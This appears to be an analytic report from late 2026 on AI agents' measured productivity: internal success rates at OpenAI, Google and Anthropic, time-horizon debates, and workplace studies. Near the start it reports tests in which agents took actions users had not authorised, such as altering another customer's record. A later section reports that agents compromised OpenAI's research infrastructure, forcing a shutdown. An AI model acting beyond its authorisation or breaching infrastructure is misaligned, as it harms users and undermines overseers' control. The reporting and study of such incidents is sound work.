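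Less dramatic overreach is fairly common in tests designed to detect it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 agents, each a different combination of model, settings and scaffold, three times on each of 30 cases. In 24.3% of the pairings of agent and case, the agent took an action the user had not authorised in at least one of the three runs. Agents completed the task safely in 75.7% of individual runs, but in all three runs for only 63.6% of pairings.

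Retrying makes this risk worse, because each new attempt is another chance for the agent to do something it shouldn't. This matters little when the agent is working on a proof, but a great deal when it can send payments. An agent can also complete its task correctly and still do something it shouldn't. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent makes the correct refund but also changes another customer's record. A user who checked only the refund would not notice the change.

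## How much work do agents finish inside OpenAI and Google?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. The tasks were work that OpenAI staff needed done, so the usual complaint that benchmark tasks are too tidy doesn't apply. However, OpenAI decided what to count, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

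### How OpenAI judged its agents

The figures come from two 2026 OpenAI reports, both titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, came out on 6 September, and the second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, came out on 18 November. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

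Real tasks don't come with hidden tests, so OpenAI used another agent as the judge. The September report describes roughly this procedure:

1. OpenAI starts from the sessions in which its researchers used coding agents. Its records cover most of this use, but not all.
2. A classifier, itself an agent, looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded.
3. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need.
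4. It leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could bias the success rate either way, because researchers may give up on an agent or use its answer without leaving any sign that they did. The sample also contains only work that researchers chose to delegate, which is probably easier for agents than the work they kept.

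The human times are estimates too, whereas METR pays people to do many of its tasks and times them. Epoch AI also relied on estimates in a study of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. This is useful outside evidence that people are using agents to complete large pieces of work, but the study covers only accepted changes, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail.

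### What they finished without help

The November figures count only tasks that agents finished with no human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a strict standard. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, agents were finishing at least 26% of such tasks with or without human help, twice the unaided figure. An intervention might be a major rescue or a one-line answer to a question, and a researcher who gives a one-line answer may still have saved most of a day.

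Success varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

That spread makes the growth harder to interpret. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work. If monitoring rises from 30% to 60% of tasks, the overall success rate goes from 41% to 57% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened, since the September report listed monitoring runs among the uses that had grown most since January. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also notes that the task mix changed and that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the gain.

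An opposite effect would make the success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI found that researchers were handing over higher-level work more often, and a vaguer three-hour task is harder than a well-defined one. Models improved a lot on fixed tests over the same months, so a change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 13% to 35%. OpenAI could settle this by having its newest agents repeat a sample of the tasks from March.

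An outside study also found low results for serving code. *InfraDev* (2026) tested six coding agents on 36 AI infrastructure tasks, and each agent solved exactly one of the ten that involved inference. GPT-6 Sol did best overall, solving 38.9% of the tasks, although it passed 78.8% of the individual tests. Most of its failures therefore left a lot of working code, which is of some use to a researcher who can fix the rest but still counts as a failure if nobody steps in.

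### The automated research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

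The definition is fairly easy to satisfy because it allows human direction and requires no particular success rate. The frequent interventions therefore don't count against OpenAI's claim. METR's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week also supports the claim, at least for tidy tasks. If "can carry out" means "sometimes does", OpenAI probably met its deadline for the intern.

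The evidence is weaker if "intern" means someone who can finish a job without help. The longest tasks for which OpenAI highlighted a success rate in September were four to eight hours long, and people had helped with over half of the successes. A month after the announcement, agents still failed to finish about two in three such tasks on their own.

Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reported that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. So agents had taken over at least some of this support work, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote.

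### What the agents cost, and what researchers think of them

Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents working in parallel ran for a total of about 25 hours for each normal day a researcher worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

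| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |

Median daily use, valued at list prices, quadrupled, while average running time slightly less than doubled. Comparing a median with an average is imprecise, and the median may have risen faster because ordinary users were catching up with the heaviest ones. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, although OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models. The heaviest users reach up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

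OpenAI surveyed 101 people for the November report. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, a team of six with agents would be worth as much as a team of ten without them, so agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Respondents didn't actually have to give up any colleagues, so this is a rough measure of enthusiasm more than of productivity.

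In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

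### What Google reports

Google has published less, and its assessment sounds less positive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that agents are automating some parts of AI research and development while people remain involved. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, meaning acceleration of the whole process from an idea to a better model. These findings are compatible because an agent can take over a step without much affecting when the next model is ready.

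The companies' incentives differ. Google's finding appears in an assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, where strong acceleration would have been bad news. OpenAI sells coding agents and was announcing that it had reached a goal. The two companies' agents may be about equally useful, and each company may have chosen the description that suited it.

The model card for Gemini 4 Argon also has data on internal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) converts these data and OpenAI's into time horizons. The ratios in the piece imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google's agents and 12 minutes for OpenAI's. This means that agents inside Google succeed four times out of five only on tasks that a person could do in about 9 minutes.

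### Does internal data contradict the time-horizon charts?

Naam's comparison figure is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. This is the predicted 80% time horizon of the best model available on 1 September, not one that METR measured. The prediction is based on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam also compares the internal data with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

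| Predicted 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Best available model, from the index | 133 | 177 |
| Models matched to those in the internal data, from the index | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Naam concludes that the charts and the forecasts built on them badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, while real research is messy. Naam doesn't blame the people who made the charts, who had no internal data.

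The most quoted ratios are unfair to the agents. The 133-fold gap compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company, and matching the models cuts the gap to 33-fold. Naam lists as one objection to the argument that Anthropic may be far ahead. Whatever the reason for the fourfold difference between the two ratios, it has nothing to do with messy work. The matched ratio also agrees better with METR's tests, which put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. If Astra's results fall off with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours, close to the 6.6 hours that Naam's matched ratio implies.

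Another objection on Naam's list is that the index may be the wrong measure. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in an index score becomes a large error when the score is converted into hours, especially for models beyond the range that METR has tested. The agreement with METR's own result suggests that this isn't a serious problem for the matched comparison, but the 26.7-hour estimate is much less reliable.

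The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. A rough check is to apply METR's curve to the two task lengths in OpenAI's November figures, treating the tasks in each group as if they all had its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown. That fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew less because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and lowers the 80% horizon. Both horizons are based on only two groups of tasks. The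 50% horizon is more reliable because the 80% horizon is far below the shortest task in either group.

At a 50% success rate, METR's result of a working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's internal result. That gap is a little over four doublings, or 15 months at METR's latest rate. OpenAI's agents did roughly as well on real research tasks in October 2026 as its models had done on METR's tests in the spring and summer of 2025. A 15-month lag is very different from agents being stuck at 12 minutes, but the gap may be widening, because OpenAI's internal doubling time is five months and METR's is 3.6.

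The remaining objection Naam lists is that some tasks are impossible, which could explain a good part of the shortfall at 80%. A researcher may ask for a result from data that turn out not to exist, or drop a request halfway through. If one task in five is like that, even a perfect agent can't do better than 80%, and it would have no meaningful 80% horizon. Excluding that fifth raises the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. Impossible tasks affect METR's results much less because METR can repair or discard a broken task.

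The human times may also mean different things. METR times people who are new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the same job will look shorter on OpenAI's scale than on METR's. If a newcomer would need three times as long, that and the correction for impossible tasks would together raise OpenAI's 80% horizon to a little over two hours, compared with the 6.6 hours that the index predicts. The gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Both assumptions favor the agents, and neither is based on measurements. The gap could also be larger than 33-fold if the estimates exaggerate how long people would take.

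Naam is right that people read too much into the charts, as METR itself has warned. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But the internal data don't refute METR's measurements, which concern other tasks. They also show fast progress by any ordinary standard, with agents going from finishing 13% of day-long jobs to finishing 35% in seven months.

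### METR's visit to Anthropic

OpenAI and Google each reported on themselves, while Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

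METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores for the company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

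With models from all developers included, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold. METR says the difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Also, "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per month, and a point at the top of the scale may not necessarily represent the same improvement as a point lower down.

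METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. No experiment compared research with and without agents, so the estimate relies on timing, interviews and usage data.

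Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The redactions therefore probably don't hide decisive proof, but outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

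Anthropic's public account had also been more definite than its private one. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. This matters because a doubling is one of the thresholds at which Anthropic is supposed to treat automated research as a greater risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

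METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, where the charts already show rapid progress, so it doesn't answer Naam. News reports tended to leave out that qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic has a measure that is closer to daily work. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentage weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate.

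### Why more agent work need not mean faster research

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human research day measures how long agents run, not how much work they finish. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that an agent that spends the afternoon retrying a failed command adds as much to the total as one that finds a bug. The figure is easy to misread as a measure of work done, and Kahn (2026) presents it that way to *Fortune* readers in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, as agents doing three days' work for every day that human researchers do. Counting words has the same weakness. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher had agents and chatbots write more than 50 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that does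 not mean research went 50 times faster.

Experiments are a better measure, since a lab learns from them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since records began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for all of the increase. More experiments only help if they are worth running, and researchers complain most about agents' judgement on questions of that kind.

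Even if agents did their part perfectly, the work they can't do would limit the overall speedup. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the time it used to, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding were instant, the researcher would get only twice as much done, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

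Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every model that Kwa (2026) applied to this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree.

The disagreement is largely about whether code can replace other work. If research needs code and thinking in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time, useful code can at most double. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had once taken at least seven eighths of the time. Otherwise, either researchers are replacing some thinking with code, for example by trying ten ideas instead of choosing carefully between them, or much of the new code isn't worth much. A reader who replied to Kwa suspects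 something like the latter, because a team that writes code more easily can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Bad output also takes up human time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on agents, asked engineers what had lost them time. Of the 67 substantive answers, 49% described output that was wrong, poor, or plausible but wrong, and 18% mentioned checking, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. The engineers' estimates of their own savings left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. This could matter a lot in a large organisation, where an hour saved by one person can mean an extra hour of review for another. Still, about half of the agent users said agents had lowered their mental load, while 31% said agents had raised it. Many used agents for tasks they would otherwise have put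 off, so some of what agents do is extra work and doesn't speed up existing work.

OpenAI ran into the problem of checking AI work in October, when it published a large batch of AI-written mathematics. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Such errors tend to be caught in mathematics, but a faulty experiment in AI research may go unnoticed until somebody has built on it.

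Agents have also held up some research. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system that its models train in after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks, though some other work resumed under tighter controls. In August, when Astra looked dangerous enough at hacking to need tighter security, the computing power that researchers used on Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week. Most of that power went to work on other models. Researchers stayed busy, and any count of experiments or agent-hours would have changed little, but work on the company's most capable model had slowed.

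## Are agents changing work and output outside the AI companies?

OpenAI's researchers have the newest agents, unlimited use of them, and colleagues who know how the agents work. Few other workplaces have any of this. Programmers elsewhere have still adopted agents quickly, and those who use them submit more code. The evidence that they finish more software is weaker, and nobody has clearly linked agents to higher profits or fewer jobs.

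### Who uses Codex, and for what

The most detailed study of agent use is *The Shift to Agentic AI*, which Johnston and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and three universities, published in June 2026. They compared people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. Software classified the requests, so the researchers did not read the messages. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June.

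Most requests to Codex concerned software, but people often asked it to explain existing code, test changes or configure programs rather than write new code. Many people in sales, marketing and recruiting departments used it to produce documents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of business users who weren't developers grew 189-fold in about ten months, though from almost nothing.

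People also asked Codex to do longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated those times, using a 0.1% sample of people who let OpenAI train on their data, and the figure counts requests whether or not Codex completed them. It also rises when people use Codex more, because each extra request is another chance to make a long one.

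### Why a share of tokens is not a share of work

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |

An active user here is anyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks. The last column is Codex's share of the text that the two products generated for each group. It is much higher than Codex's share of users because an agent writes code and commands over many steps, while a chatbot may write only a short reply. Suppose nine people in an office each get 1,000 tokens from ChatGPT, and the tenth person gets 20,000 from Codex. Codex then accounts for 69% of the office's tokens but only 10% of its users.

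Johnston and colleagues' data show the same effect. The average engineer with a business account got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all such engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Even at OpenAI, the average worker got a little over 85% of their tokens from Codex, well below the 99.8% that Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* and others reported.

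The average worker's share also doesn't measure how much of the job Codex does. It includes tokens from failed runs and leaves out meetings, phone calls, anything people write themselves, and whatever they do with Claude or Gemini. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had it running for 2.5 hours, though some of that time probably came from runs that overlapped.

The share of users better measures how far agents have spread, though it counts someone who tried Codex once the same as someone who uses it all day. The figure for individuals is probably also out of date, because ChatGPT Work brought the same technology to free accounts a month after the paper came out.

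### Google's users and the national surveys

Google publishes less detail. Antigravity, its code editor for agents, had more than 1.5 million weekly users just over two months after launch, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. By July it had more than 2.4 million, according to the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), while Codex had over 5 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because it leaves out people who use agents in the Gemini app or Jules.

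Google's other figures mix agents with chatbots. The Next Web's *Pichai opens Cloud Next 2026 with $240B backlog, 750M Gemini users* (2026) reports that Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for workplaces, had eight million paid seats at 2,800 companies. A seat is a licence, which an employee may never use. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives a better measure of use, reporting that the number of paid users active each month grew 40% in a quarter. Developers' use of Google's models rose from 16 billion tokens a minute in the spring to 22 billion in July. By October it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Agents may well account for much of that growth, but these totals have the same weakness as Codex's token share.

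National surveys cover more of the economy but count every kind of AI. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Both Gallup figures include people who only ask a chatbot to shorten emails, so the share of employees who knowingly use an agent every day must be below 16%, and is probably far below.

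### METR's trials of programmers

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on programmers is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. It had the same design as METR's trial of 57 developers, which began that August, but included only 16, all experienced and working on open-source projects they already knew. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Critics of AI still quote this result, but the developers were using the tools of early 2025, most of a year before Karpathy and others thought coding agents had begun to work.

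METR published the results of the larger follow-up trial in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Besides the developers who refused to take part, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. And some developers did other work while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken.

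Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with an agent. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for this with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

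The 47% is also questionable because the developer might never have done the 20-hour task without an agent. The agent's work would then be extra output, which may be worth far less than 18 hours of the developer's time. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by asking 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling* reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but to create only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's first trial had already shown that developers judge their own speed badly.

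### What company records show

Two studies from 2026 used company records rather than surveys or timed tasks. Both counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A pull request is merged when the project accepts it.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January. The researchers used the records of colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools. Over the next four months, the engineers merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). To check the method, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and correctly found no effect. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference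 that could be due to chance.

These engineers already had GitHub Copilot in their editors, including its agent mode, so the 24% is only the increase from adding the two command-line agents. But the engineers had chosen to start using them early, and may have differed from their colleagues in ways the October check would miss. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so their finding that Copilot CLI raised output by about twice as much as Claude Code deserves more suspicion than the overall result.

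In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the firm paid for as much AI as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

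AI explains only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 46% above the old level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

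Code review became less thorough, however. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, but some of the damage from poorly reviewed code may take longer than ten months to appear.

The results also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. Much important software is old, so results from a company with newer code may not predict what a bank can expect.

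### More code, slightly more software

After a pull request is merged, there are still steps to complete before it becomes part of a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed these later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

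| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weight on AI's output A and human effort H, total output is:

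(½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling A alone raises output by 21%, while making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because human effort is then the only limit. Under these assumptions, better coding agents would add little more until they also took over some of the reviewing and deciding.

A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain in most industries if the releases were worth as much as before. Demirer and colleagues looked for evidence of that value in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some of the stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could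 be.

The two studies differ on whether better models help. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the timing of the effects matched major model launches. The study by He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users after any of three releases, including Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a major improvement. But by the last release, only 36 developers at the firm were still working without AI, too few for a useful comparison. The larger study, by Demirer and colleagues, is better evidence on this question.

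There is little evidence from outside programming. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial with 7,137 office workers, but it tested an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing that predates today's agents. The assistant saved people time, especially on email, but didn't much change which tasks they did or how many. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial listed in a public registry, is more relevant. Its Harvard investigators planned to compare agents built with local knowledge, a centrally built agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot at one large company. They scheduled the trial for eleven days in February 2026, which is too short to show whether a company reorganises its work.

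### Profits, jobs and revenue

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. That is disappointing after a year in which coding agents improved so much, but the figure doesn't measure the size of the effect. A company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 5% would be counted the same way both times.

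The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs. It is hard to explain, though the report names AI as a possible cause.

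Agents cannot have started this decline, because in April 2023 AutoGPT was a few weeks old and could barely find an email address. Agents could have deepened it since late 2025, and employers may have held back on hiring because they expected agents to improve. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain much of the gap, and a national total doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

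Revenue shows that customers see some value in AI. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Google's cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

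Neither company's revenue total separates agents from chatbots, and Google's also includes the computing power it rents to other businesses. Customers may be paying for experiments they later abandon. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so their payments don't cover its costs. Revenue is therefore better evidence that customers expect agents to be useful than that agents have already paid off.

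### Why effects lag behind ability

Checking agents' work is the most direct cause of delay. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing programs for economic statistics. The agents eliminated almost all the obvious failures, where a program doesn't run or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, where it runs and gives a wrong number. Researchers therefore still have to check results that look fine.

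Companies also have to decide what an agent may open, change and send. Broader permissions let an agent do more work but also more damage, as the tests of unauthorised actions showed. If it sends a customer the wrong contract, the company is responsible. A manager may sensibly keep a person in charge of such work even when the agent would make fewer mistakes, because the company knows how to train, insure and discipline employees.

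Reorganising the work takes longer still. Johnston and colleagues cite the economist Paul David's account of how factories adopted electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the floor, which took decades. Software is easier to rearrange than a factory, but a company that doubles the code it writes without changing how it reviews code will get a backlog of unreviewed code, or the less thorough reviews that He and colleagues found.

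Agent use also seems to spread between colleagues. At Microsoft, engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI were roughly three times as high when more than a quarter of their wider team already used it as when nobody did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't rule out that similar people simply work in the same teams.

Price is a more complicated obstacle, because spending on agents can rise even as the cost of a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent. Yet at the firm with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856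 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

Both can be true because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed task, while developers change how they use agents. When a task gets cheaper, they give agents longer ones, run several at once or switch to a newer model. At $856 a month, an agent costs far less than the engineer who uses it, so price alone probably isn't stopping most firms from starting. It could limit heavy use, though, since few companies could afford the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day for every employee.

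### Slow diffusion or limited usefulness?

One interpretation is that the evidence reflects ordinary slow diffusion: programmers have had agents they find useful for about a year, most firms have barely begun to use them, and a survey showing flat profits is to be expected at this stage. Another is that agents produce a lot of code and text that isn't worth much, and that more time won't change this.

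Codex use in OpenAI's legal department is a small piece of evidence that agents are spreading slowly outside the AI companies. In January 2026 the department barely used Codex. By June its average lawyer got more than 85% of their tokens from Codex, compared with 1.9% for legal staff at other organisations. Those organisations could buy the same product, so the difference must come largely from access, training and encouragement. But OpenAI's lawyers had a strong push from their employer, and the share of tokens from Codex doesn't measure the quality or speed of their legal work.

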